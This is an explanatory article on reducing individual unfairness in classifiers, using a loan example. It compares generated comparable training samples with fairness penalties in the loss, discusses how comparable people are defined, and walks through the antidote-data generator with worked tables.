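# Reducing individual unfairness: augmented training data versus penalties in the training loss

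## Individual unfairness and the two remedies

In machine learning, individual unfairness means that a model treats people differently even though they are alike in every relevant respect. Suppose a man and a woman apply to the same bank for the same loan. Both earn about $60,000 a year, have held their jobs for five years, and have missed one card payment. The bank's model puts his chance of repaying at 0.71 and hers at 0.58. The bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.65, so only the man gets the loan.

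Sex is a sensitive attribute, a feature like race or age that should not by itself change a person's treatment. The two applicants are comparable samples, inputs that count as alike in every respect relevant to the decision, whatever their sensitive attributes. The difference between their scores, 0.13, is the comparable-pair gap. Two kinds of method try to shrink this gap during training. One adds generated comparable samples to the training data, and the other penalises the gap directly.

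This couple is fictional, but researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a test in which language models acted as loan officers and recommended an interest rate for each simulated mortgage applicant twice, once with the race given as white and once as Black. In the simple version, the two rates differed in 51% of cases. The differences were fewer and smaller with a longer prompt that included financial details, such as the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

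Two tests from 2026 signalled race only through the applicant's name, and neither found a gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and saw no difference in approvals or in the model's confidence. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an audit, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. Differences in how the questions were asked probably explain part of the disagreement with the 2025 result.

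Language models are not the standard tool for scoring credit. Tripathy and Buckmann note that they usually do worse than established predictive models on tables of financial records. A bank like the one above would more likely use a smaller classifier trained on records of past borrowers.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "will repay" and "will not repay". It learns from a training set of earlier borrowers' records. Each record contains features, such as income and payment history, and a label that shows whether the borrower repaid (1) or did not (0).

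The model uses the features to compute a number called a logit, which can take any value. A fixed function then converts the logit into a predicted probability p between 0 and 1. The logit equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so the man's probability of 0.71 corresponds to a logit of 0.895, and the woman's 0.58 to a logit of 0.323. The gap between them is 0.13 in probability and 0.57 in logits. The bank chooses the 0.65 threshold separately.

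Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice for a yes-or-no label is log loss, which equals −ln(p) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not. If both applicants were in the training set and had repaid, he would add 0.34 to the total loss and she would add 0.54. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly calculates which small change to each of the model's internal weights would lower the total loss, then makes those changes.

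Each term in that total involves only one person and that person's label, so nothing in it compares the man with the woman. If women in the bank's records defaulted somewhat more often, for whatever reason, the model can lower its total loss by scoring women lower. Comparable applicants can then get different scores even if the training procedure has no fault.

Deleting the column for sex works unevenly as a fix because other features can carry the same information. In *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, Li, Xia and Liu (2023) found that dropping the sensitive attributes helped a good deal on law-school records but barely narrowed the gap for most of the pairs they measured in a census dataset.

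### Measuring how well the model does its task

A builder who narrows the gap also wants to preserve the model's utility, meaning how well it predicts. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure of utility when one outcome is much more common than the other. For example, if 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone is right 90% of the time but is useless, because it identifies none of the 100 who would not repay.

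The true positive rate is the share of real repayers whom the model classes as repayers, and the true negative rate is the share of real defaulters whom it classes as defaulters. The approve-everyone model has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. The model therefore scores 50%, no better than a coin toss.

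Other measures use the scores directly, without fixing a threshold. ROC AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an ROC AUC of 1.0, and a random one about 0.5.

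Average precision combines precision, the share of people classed as positive who really are positive, with recall, another name for the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a precision Pₙ and a recall Rₙ at each step n. Average precision is the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ over all steps, so each precision is weighted by the recall gained at that step. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of positives in the data, which would be 0.9 for the bank above and far lower for a rare disease. Comparing average precision across datasets is therefore risky.

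A model can do well on all of these and still be individually unfair. In Li and colleagues' experiments on census records, an ordinary logistic regression classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.90, but its scores for two comparable people with the positive label differed by about 32 percentage points on average.

### Similar people, similar outputs

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier M assigns to each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, written Mx. A metric d(x, y) states how far apart two people are for the purposes of the task, and a second distance D states how far apart their two distributions are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

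D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The distance between two outputs may not exceed the distance between the two inputs. This is a Lipschitz condition. Many later versions multiply the input distance by a constant L, which sets how strict the rule is.

With only two outcomes, one natural choice of D is the difference in probability. Suppose the bank granted each loan by lottery, with the applicant's score as the chance of success. D would then be 0.13, and the bank would satisfy the condition only if the metric placed the two applicants at least 0.13 apart. A metric that placed them 0.02 apart would allow a difference of at most 0.02. The bank's fixed threshold raises D to 1, because he is certain to get the loan and she is certain not to. This is one reason Dwork and colleagues work with randomised decisions. Li and colleagues apply the idea to the model's scores, without the threshold.

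Dwork and colleagues also offer a distance based on ratios. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of any one outcome. In the lottery, refusal has the largest ratio, 0.42 to 0.29, so the distance is 0.37. The size of a gap therefore depends on which distance is used, and anyone who wants to penalise gaps has to choose one.

A classifier that gives everybody the same score meets the condition but is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among all those that meet the condition, a problem that standard linear programming can solve. Their method requires the condition to hold for every pair, whereas adding samples or a penalty pushes a model towards the condition without guaranteeing that it holds.

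The metric is the hard part, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to one is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. A bad metric can itself introduce unfairness. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a school treats applicants with identical grades and test scores as similar and so ignores how demanding each one's curriculum was. Much of the later experimental work uses a cruder rule instead of a full metric, classifying two people only as comparable or not.

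### Individual and group fairness

Individual unfairness is close to what American law calls disparate treatment, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out. Much of the research on fair machine learning, however, concerns group fairness, which compares averages across groups. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a model to give the good outcome to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates. A model can satisfy one without the other. In an example from Google, a university receives 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 90 qualified in the first group and 10 in the second. It admits half of the qualified applicants in each group, which satisfies equality of opportunity. Counting the unqualified applicants it also admits, it takes 48 people from the first group and 14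 from the second, which violates statistical parity.

Fairness on average across groups doesn't guarantee fair treatment of any particular person. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that meets statistical parity by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a minority, and later cites their failures to justify discrimination. The Lipschitz condition rules this out as long as the metric separates qualified people from unqualified ones.

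Individual fairness can leave large differences between groups, as another example from Dwork and colleagues shows. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender shows a worse loan offer to everyone with a low score. This meets the condition because people with similar scores see the same offer, but members of the minority are nine times as likely to get the worse one. Dwork and colleagues prove that the difference in average treatment their condition permits depends on how far apart the two groups are under the metric. Individual fairness brings statistical parity when the groups are close but not when they are far apart, and in that case forcing parity means treating similar people differently. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine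 Learning*, review methods that try to balance the two aims and report that under common conditions no model can fully satisfy both except in trivial cases. A bank that treats comparable applicants alike may therefore still lend to its customer groups at very different rates.

### Before, during and after training

Researchers usually sort fairness methods by when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting records or adding new ones. In-processing changes the training, often through an extra term in the loss. Post-processing adjusts only the trained model's outputs, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Thresholds that differ by group can equalise approval rates, but two people with the same score may then get different answers.

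The most common stage for intervention depends on the literature reviewed. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite Hort and colleagues' 2024 review of 341 studies, which lists 123 pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing methods. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 studies and lists 33 pre-processing, 30 in-processing and 45 post-processing methods.

### The two remedies

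Augmentation is a form of pre-processing. For a man in the bank's records, a program generates a comparable woman, and the builder adds her to the training set and trains as usual. The training data then contains similar people with different sensitive attributes and the same outcome, so distinguishing between them does less to reduce the model's training loss. Google's course page *Fairness* (2024) lists augmenting the data as one of the two main strategies against bias, but there it means collecting more real records, which can be expensive or legally impossible. Generated records avoid that obstacle but may not resemble real people. The page also warns that extra data with the same imbalance as the original will probably not help, which applies to generated records too.

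The gap penalty is a form of in-processing. The builder can leave the data unchanged and add to the loss a term that grows as the model treats comparable inputs more differently. The penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between errors on the labels and gaps between people. Adjusting the loss is the other strategy on Google's list, and the page describes two versions. MinDiff penalises differences between the score distributions of two groups, so it is a tool for group fairness. Counterfactual Logit Pairing penalises different predictions for two examples that differ only in a sensitive attribute, so it aims at individual fairness. According to the page, a builder can also combine extra data with a penalty.

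Augmentation works with almost any training software, including packages whose loss the user cannot change, but it requires a source of realistic examples of comparable people. A penalty requires access to the training code and a value for λ. The two methods may also differ in how much accuracy they lose for the same reduction in the gap. Researchers ran most of the direct comparisons between 2018 and 2023, on tables of personal records and on text classifiers.

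Both remedies usually require the builder to know which attribute to vary, and in lending that information may be missing. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lending platform, notes that the law bars lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics. The platform had to estimate race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names.

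## Deciding which people count as comparable

To generate a comparable woman for a man in the bank's records, or to penalise the gap between their scores, a builder needs a rule for who is comparable to whom. The rule also determines what the measured gap means, because only the pairs it selects are measured. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that notions of individual fairness should be based on comparisons, and that finite evidence should be enough to show any failure. Two records and their scores are evidence of this kind. They also want unfairness to have a direction, which the comparable-pair gap lacks, since a gap of 0.13 is the same whichever applicant got the lower score.

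### Changing only the sensitive attribute

The strictest rule requires two people to match on everything except the sensitive attributes. If each record x consists of sensitive features s, continuous features c (such as income) and discrete features d (such as type of housing), then x and x′ are comparable when c = c′, d = d′ and s ≠ s′. Real pairs this close are rare, as Li and colleagues point out, so researchers who use the rule usually create the second record by copying a real one and changing the entry for sex or race. They then compare the model's scores for the two records.

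A model trained without the sensitive column always passes this test, because a record and its flipped copy are the same input and the gap is therefore zero for everyone. Suppose the bank's first model subtracts 0.57 from the logit of every woman. The builder deletes the column for sex and retrains, and the new model subtracts 0.57 from the logit of anyone who has had a career break. If 80% of the women and 10% of the men have had one, the new model still subtracts 0.40 more from women than from men on average. That is 70% of the original difference, but the gap on the flip test is zero.

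Flipping a protected attribute can also produce unrealistic records. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of race and zip code, which are correlated because of segregation. Changing the race but keeping the zip code can give a combination that is rare or absent in the real population. Changing age can produce even less realistic records, such as one Li and colleagues describe in which a child of 5 or 10 holds a doctorate or earns $80,000 a year. A model's score for that child is poor evidence of how it treats real applicants.

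### Swapping identity words in text

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) adapts the same rule to text, for classifiers that detect toxic comments. One such model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The rule uses a list of identity terms, 50 in the paper's experiments. For any two terms on the list, a program exchanges the two terms throughout the comment, and each version this produces counts as comparable to the original. A comment that contains no listed term has no comparable version, so the test does not cover it.

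A builder can also replace every listed term with one placeholder, a counterpart to deletion that Garg and colleagues call blindness. Swapping one listed term for another then leaves the input unchanged. A model can still distinguish "Christians go to church" from "Jews go to temple", because the words "church" and "temple" still differ.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the prediction. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score the first higher. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals. If training pushes the two scores together, a filter will let through more insults against gay people or block more harmless remarks, and Garg and colleagues warn that this may harm the more vulnerable group. Blindness causes the same problem because it always gives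 both sentences the same score. Asymmetric counterfactuals also exist outside text. For example, a model of breast cancer risk should score a man and a woman differently even if their records are otherwise identical.

No program can reliably detect asymmetric pairs, in which swapping the identity term in a comment changes the toxicity score it deserves. Garg and colleagues expected fewer of these pairs among comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless. Most swaps also make a comment harmless if it is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, which creates an asymmetric pair. They therefore concentrated their analysis on non-toxic comments and also tried a penalty that applied only to those. This rule of thumb fails on "That's so straight", a harmless comment that becomes an insult when "straight" is replaced with "gay". As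 a separate check, they used artificial sentences built from templates, in which toxicity depends only on the words around the identity term.

### Whether race can change on its own

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection to flipping in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). She rejects the idea that discrimination is the effect of changing race on otherwise identical people. She starts from the constructivist view that slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schooling, rather than biology, created racial categories. On this view, someone's race is partly a social position, and its outward signs affect how others interpret that person's other traits, so no two people are identical apart from race. Treating them as if they were reduces race to skin colour or a name. Kohler-Hausmann grants that experimenters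 can get round the practical problem, for instance by sending employers matching CVs under different names, but she argues that the comparison still misdescribes what race is.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, takes an example from this debate in which a prosecutor reads the file of someone arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A Black arrestee is "expected" there and a white arrestee is "unexpected", so the same address has a different meaning in the two files. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) goes further and concludes that race cannot be changed while everything else is kept fixed, because race is bound up with where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they can get.

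Some replies propose changing something easier to manipulate than race itself. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that experiments vary the decision-maker's perception of a person's race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports the criticism that perception does not capture the many dimensions of race itself. According to Leavitt's summary, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that a racial cue such as a name also changes how people see other traits, and that this is part of what makes it a racial cue.

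Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies with Kohler-Hausmann's own example of an imaginary society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Weinberger agrees that the cape does not explain why Royals have their status, but argues that a researcher can still test whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently by giving a commoner a cape and a stick and watching whether people step aside. This is a good test because the cape reliably signals status outside the experiment. Weinberger concedes that some comparisons need a moral choice. If a firm dismisses a man for being married to a man, one can compare him with a woman married to a man or with a woman married to a woman, and the facts alone do not settle which comparison to use.

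Another reply is to keep treating race itself as the cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) compares race to a colour. Turning a red object blue always means changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but we can still ask what effect the change from red to blue has. Similarly, changing a person's race means changing some of the lower-level facts that make it up, such as appearance, ancestry and social circumstances. The researcher has to state which facts change, and others can then dispute the list.

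Leavitt argues that an effect of race need not be measured with everything else equal. Holding all other traits fixed gives one legitimate effect, even if it requires an unusual comparison, such as with a white man arrested in Brownsville, because he is still white. Letting the other traits vary as they do between the groups gives another legitimate effect. The choice can change the result. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates and found no effect with all else equal, but a clear preference when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity.

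For a classifier, the flip test is well defined because it edits a column or a word, and the replies are convincing on this point. Garg and colleagues defend their own method this way, saying that it changes words in a text and not anyone's identity. But a zero gap on the test shows only that the recorded category has no direct effect on the score, and deleting the category would achieve that. Someone still has to decide whether features such as the zip code should stay fixed when the category is flipped.

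### Matching people within thresholds

The alternative to inventing a second person is to find a real one who is close enough. Li and colleagues scale every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1 and choose two thresholds, T_d and T_c. Under their Definition 2.1, two people are comparable if they meet three conditions:

1. They differ in at most T_d discrete features.
2. They differ by at most T_c in every continuous feature.
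3. They have the same label.

The sensitive attributes of two comparable people may differ in any way. Li and colleagues mostly used T_d = 1 and T_c = 0.025. Suppose incomes in the bank's records run from $20,000 to $220,000 and time in the current job from 0 to 40 years. A difference of 0.025 is then $5,000 in income or one year in the job. The man from the earlier example earns $60,000, has held his job for five years, has missed one payment, rents his home, has a degree and repaid his loan. The table compares him with five women.

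| Woman | Income | Years in job | Discrete features that differ from his | Repaid | Comparable to him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $62,000 | 5 | housing | yes | yes |
| Beth | $66,000 | 5 | none | yes | no, incomes differ by 0.03 |
| Carla | $60,000 | 5 | housing, education | yes | no, two discrete differences |
| Dina | $60,000 | 5 | none | no | no, labels differ |
| Eva | $64,000 | 6 | missed payments (she has none) | yes | yes |

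The rule treats any gap between Eva and the man as unfair, even though she is the better risk on every feature that differs. It also leaves out Dina, who matches him on every recorded feature. Li and colleagues present the definition as one example among many, and say a builder could require some features to be identical. Missed payments would be an obvious choice here.

This rule also allows two people to be comparable to a third but not to each other. Someone earning $64,000 can be comparable to people earning $60,000 and $68,000, even though those two are too far apart to be comparable. A model that gave every comparable pair equal scores would have to give all three people the same score. With enough people in between, it could hardly use income at all. A small difference in scores is therefore a more sensible target than zero.

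Real pairs can be scarce even under this looser rule. Li and colleagues report these counts for their training sets. In a positive pair, both people have the positive label, such as an income above $50,000 in the census dataset Adult.

| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Positive pairs | Negative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 30,162 | marital status | 739 | 38,826 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4,626 | race and sex | 24,292 | 8,116 |
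| Law School (bar exam) | 15,598 | race | 13,425 | 1,068 |
| Oulad (online courses) | 16,177 | age band | 33,747 | 5,869 |
| Dutch (census) | 45,315 | sex | 1,460,028 | 1,301,376 |

Of the about 455 million possible pairs of people in Adult's training set, fewer than 40,000 qualify as comparable. Its test set has only 193 positive pairs, so the average gap of 32 percentage points that Li and colleagues measured for such pairs comes from a small sample. Far more pairs qualify in the Dutch census, probably because many of its records are nearly alike. Li and colleagues removed 8,549 duplicates from its test set alone.

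On the Law School dataset, a threshold of T_c = 0.025 gave too few comparable pairs to learn from, so Li and colleagues raised it to 0.1. They chose their thresholds to supply enough pairs, and did not argue that people within 0.1 of each other deserve the same score.

Popoola and Sheppard instead compare applicants only on financial features, such as income, credit score and length of credit history, and leave out strong proxies for race, including zip code. They match each applicant with the most similar person from the other group who has the same label, or with nobody if that person is too different. Two applicants with the same finances can therefore be comparable even if they live in very different neighbourhoods. Penalising the gap between the model's predictions for them would tend to reduce its use of zip code, which would not happen if applicants were also matched on zip code.

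### The equal-label condition

Both of these matching rules require the two people to have the same label. Popoola and Sheppard argue that two borrowers who both repaid were equally creditworthy, so a difference in how the model treats them can't reflect a real difference in risk. They acknowledge that recorded labels may be wrong about creditworthiness, partly because only approved applicants have a repayment record. A woman whom the bank wrongly refused has no label, so a rule that requires matching labels can't pair her with anyone.

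The equal-label condition does the most harm where the label records a human decision. Suppose the label shows whether a loan officer approved the application, and the records contain 100 pairs of a man and a woman with identical finances. In 70 pairs the officer treated both the same, and in 30 only the man got the loan. Those 30 pairs are the evidence of discrimination, and the condition removes them. A model that copied the officer's decisions would have no gap on the other 70 and would look perfectly fair. Labels that record events can have the same problem. In the Adult dataset, if employers paid one of two equally qualified people more than $50,000 and the other less, the condition removes the pair.

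Requiring comparable people to have the same label also excludes pairs whose outcomes differ only by chance. If two borrowers each have a 70% chance of repaying, independently of each other, their outcomes will differ 42% of the time. And when a bank has to decide on two new applicants, it can't use the rule to tell whether they are comparable, because neither has a label yet. Dwork and colleagues' original condition does not use labels. But without the same-label requirement, training pulls together the scores of people with different outcomes, which works directly against the ordinary training loss.

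### Neighbourhoods in a similarity graph

A similarity graph replaces separate pairs with a neighbourhood around each person. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, represent person i by a vector of features zᵢ and connect i to everyone within a distance τ. Before measuring distance, they remove the main directions in which the average features of the sensitive groups differ. Two people whose records differ mostly in ways typical of their groups can therefore end up close together. Each neighbour j gets the weight

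Wᵢⱼ = exp(−γ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²),

and the unfairness score for i is the difference between i's own prediction and the weighted average prediction in the neighbourhood. In the main experiments τ is 5 and γ is 0.001, so a neighbour at the very edge still has 97.5% of the weight of an identical person. The average is almost unweighted, and nearly everything depends on τ.

Averaging neighbours' predictions can hide large gaps. In an example from Zhao and Ng, a person with a prediction of 0.5 has two neighbours with predictions of 0 and 1. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the person's unfairness score is zero, even though each neighbour's prediction differs from the person's by 0.5. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the gaps between individual neighbours.

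People without neighbours are a separate problem, because the method connects everyone to themselves. An isolated person's average is therefore their own prediction, and their unfairness score is zero. Zhao and Ng stress that this score reflects a lack of coverage and is not evidence of fair treatment. At τ = 5, 1.5% of the people tested in Adult and 0.3% in Compas were isolated. In WHAS, a set of 481 records for predicting mortality, 25% or 27% were isolated, depending on the type of model. Counting isolated people as fair can make a model look much fairer than it is. If a quarter of the people are isolated and 40% of the rest have scores above the tolerance, the overall rate of violations is only 30%.

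Raising τ gives more people a neighbour but makes the neighbours less alike. When Zhao and Ng raised it from about 4.7 to 6.8 on Adult, the share of people without a neighbour in the training data fell from 2.9% to 0.4%, while the share of all possible pairs that the graph connected rose from 5% to 25%. The models' average unfairness score rose from 0.15 to 0.22 in one version of the method. Even 5% of pairs is hundreds of times the share that qualifies under Li and colleagues' thresholds on the same census data. Unlike their rule, the graph does not require equal labels or different sensitive attributes, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference. Results from the two rules are therefore not comparable, even when both papers call the outcome individual fairness.

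Adding people to the data or removing them can change who someone is compared with, and therefore their unfairness score, even if the model's prediction for that person stays the same.

### Learning the measure of similarity

All these rules depend on someone's choice of features and thresholds. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey, points out that defining an agreed metric seems to require solving a fairness problem first. Some researchers try to learn the metric from human judgements instead.

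Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a similarity metric from people's answers to questions of the form "is individual i more similar to individual j or k?" People may find this easier than putting a number on similarity. The metric is a Mahalanobis distance, √((x − y)ᵀM(x − y)), in which the matrix M sets how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. The method assumes that people choose j more often the closer j is to i, and adjusts M to fit their answers. Olson and colleagues prove that the procedure converges quickly to the true metric, and their experiments suggest that a model that is fair under the learned metric is similarly fair under the true one. Both results assume that people's answers are based on a single true metric. If respondents disagree about what matters, the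 learned metric may not represent any of their views.

*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) had ten annotators per community judge whether the two defendants in each of 500 pairs from the Compas data were similarly situated, and took the majority verdict. Ties counted as "not similarly situated", which left those pairs without protection. The study then fitted a distance d to the verdicts, with σ(5(1 − d)) as the probability that a pair is similar, where σ converts a logit into a probability. That probability is 99% at a distance of 0, 50% at 1 and under 1% at 2. In a further stage, annotators saw pairs that the community's standard already classed as similar and judged whether the difference in the defendants' scores was acceptable, and these judgements set the tolerated gap.

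The choice of features still matters. The fitted distance in *Elicited Adaptation* used age, prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, the degree of the charge, and sex. Because it includes sex, the distance can place a man and a woman with identical criminal records some way apart, and a model could then score them differently without breaking the rule.

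## Adding generated comparable samples to the training data

Augmentation changes the training set and leaves the training procedure alone. It has five steps:

1. Choose a person from the training set, with features x and label y.
2. Generate versions of that person with other values of the sensitive attribute.
3. Discard the versions that break the chosen rule for comparable samples.
4. Give each remaining version the original person's label y, a step known here as label copying.
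5. Train as usual on the real and generated records together.

The loss is still a sum of ordinary errors, ℓ(f(x), y), but over both the original and the generated records. The augmentation ratio is the number of generated records divided by the number of original ones, so adding 15,000 generated records to 30,000 real ones gives a ratio of 50%.

Suppose the bank has records of 150 borrowers with identical finances. Of the 100 men, 80 repaid, and of the 50 women, 30 did. A model with sex as an input will learn to score these men 0.80 and these women 0.60. The builder then adds a female copy of every man and a male copy of every woman, keeping the original labels. Each sex now has 150 records, 110 of them labelled "repaid", and the score that minimises the loss is 0.73 for both. If the builder copies only a representative half of each group, a ratio of 50%, the scores become 0.76 for men and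 0.70 for women, which cuts the gap from 0.20 to 0.06.

### Flips, word swaps and random changes

The simplest generator, the flip, copies a sample and changes only the sensitive attribute. Adding every flipped copy of every sample makes that attribute uninformative, because each combination of the other features and the label then occurs equally often with each of its values. Like deleting the column, this doesn't change how proxies such as career breaks relate to the label, because each copy keeps the original's career break and label. The generator has to change a proxy as well to weaken it.

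For text, a program swaps identity words. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language models, offers a two-sided version, which keeps both the original sentence and the altered one, and a one-sided version, which drops the original. One-sided swapping can teach the model the opposite stereotype. For example, if most sentences about nurses say "she" and the builder swaps all of them, most will then say "he".

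Random perturbation also makes small changes to the other features. Li and colleagues compared their own generator with this method. Their implementation of it changes at most T_d discrete features to random values, shifts each continuous feature by a random amount between −T_c and T_c, and changes a random number of sensitive attributes. The resulting copies always stay within the thresholds, but nothing ensures that the changed values are consistent with one another.

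A builder can also search the training data for a real match. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes methods that look for a similar record with the same label but a different sensitive attribute. The matching record is realistic, but it is already in the training set, so adding it again only gives it more weight.

### Why realism matters

The previous section's example of a child with a doctorate shows what can go wrong when a program changes only age. Suppose the original is a 45-year-old with a doctorate who earns over $50,000, and the copy is a ten-year-old with the same degree and label. A simple classifier has one weight for age, and reducing that weight can help it fit the copy. But the smaller weight also applies to real 20-year-olds, and the classifier may now wrongly predict that some of them earn over $50,000. The model becomes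 less accurate, and the copy represents no real person who could benefit.

Generated records can also be malformed. A table usually stores a category such as education in one-hot form, with a column for each degree, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Li and colleagues point out that methods that perturb these columns as if they were continuous can produce a record of someone with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate.

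Flipping a sensitive attribute does more damage when the attribute is closely tied to other features. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) measures these ties with mutual information, which is zero when two features are independent. The strongest tie in the Adult census data, at 0.73, is between marital status and "relationship", a feature with values such as "husband" and "not in family". If only a married man's marital status is changed to "divorced", the resulting record still lists him as a "husband".

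To generate a comparable sample, Dahal and Kacker flip an attribute if its mutual information with each other feature is at most 0.1, and otherwise use a trained generator. They then check the result against constraints mined from the data. When they flipped race or sex in Compas, at least 99% of records met the constraints. In a German credit dataset, age and sex also had low mutual information with other features, at 0.04, but only 43% of records with a flipped age and 45% of those with a flipped sex met the constraints. Mutual information between two features can miss a constraint that involves several features at once.

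### The antidote generator

Li and colleagues train a generator to change the sensitive attribute and adjust the other features to match. They call its filtered output antidote data. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network, where it trains against a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated records from real ones.

**Encoding the record.** Continuous features often have several peaks. Weekly working hours, for instance, may cluster around 20 and 40. The method therefore fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves called modes, to each continuous feature. For a value c, it calculates how likely each mode k is to have produced it, from the mode's weight wₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ:

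pₖ ∝ wₖ · N(c; μₖ, σₖ²).

It draws one mode at random with these probabilities and replaces c with a one-hot indicator of the mode and the position within that mode, v = (c − μₖ) / 4σₖ. Discrete and sensitive features are also one-hot encoded.

The generator creates a new record from the encoded one, the requested sensitive attributes and a vector of random noise. The noise lets it produce several versions of the same person. Its output has the same format as the encoded input, and the program converts each mode and position back into an ordinary number.

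Categories are hard to generate because gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly, while a valid record has exactly one degree. Gumbel softmax works around this by adding random noise to each category's score, dividing the results by a number called the temperature, and converting them into shares that sum to 1. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2. With two categories, if one score is 1 higher than the other after the noise is added, its share is e⁵, or about 148, times the other's. The output is nearly one-hot but still smooth enough for training.

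The discriminator receives a person's record, a candidate match, and the difference between the two encoded records. In the real examples, the match is another person in the training set who is comparable under Definition 2.1, which uses the thresholds T_d and T_c. In the fake examples, the generator produces the match. The discriminator can therefore give a record a lower score because it looks unrealistic or because it is too far from the original.

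Write d for the discriminator's score, which is high for pairs that look real. The discriminator minimises

d(generated pair) − d(real pair),

and the generator minimises

cross-entropy(requested attributes, generated attributes) − d(generated pair).

The cross-entropy term penalizes the generator for producing the wrong sensitive attribute. Another penalty keeps training stable. The formulas don't include the thresholds because the discriminator learns them from the real pairs. A developer can therefore change the definition of "comparable" without rewriting the loss, if the data contains enough pairs that meet the new definition.

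**Filtering.** This training only encourages the generator to respect the thresholds. On Adult, nearly all generated records soon had the requested sensitive attribute, but some still broke the limits on other features, most often continuous ones. A final step checks every record against Definition 2.1 and discards those that fail. For each person, Li and colleagues request records with each of the other values of the sensitive attribute, and they can repeat the round with new noise to obtain more data. The augmentation ratio in their main experiments ranged from 45% on Adult to 523% on Oulad, which contains records of online students. They also use the antidote data for worst-case training, which changes the loss.

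### One record from start to finish

A fictional man in the Adult data is 38 and married, and his relationship entry is "husband". He works 44 hours a week as a manager and earns over $50,000. Marital status is the sensitive attribute, T_d is 1 and T_c is 0.025. If hours in the data run from 1 to 99, a comparable person's hours may differ from his by at most two.

Suppose the mixture for hours has three modes, with means of 20, 40 and 55, standard deviations of 5, 2 and 6, and weights of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. His 44 hours then have an 84% probability of belonging to the middle mode and a 16% probability of belonging to the top one. The program randomly selects the middle mode and stores his position in it as (44 − 40) / 8 = 0.5. The builder requests a divorced version, and four rounds of noise produce four candidates.

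| Candidate | Relationship | Occupation | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not in family | manager | 42 | kept |
| 2 | not in family | sales | 44 | discarded, two discrete differences |
| 3 | not in family | manager | 47 | discarded, hours differ by 0.031 |
| 4 | husband | manager | 44 | kept |

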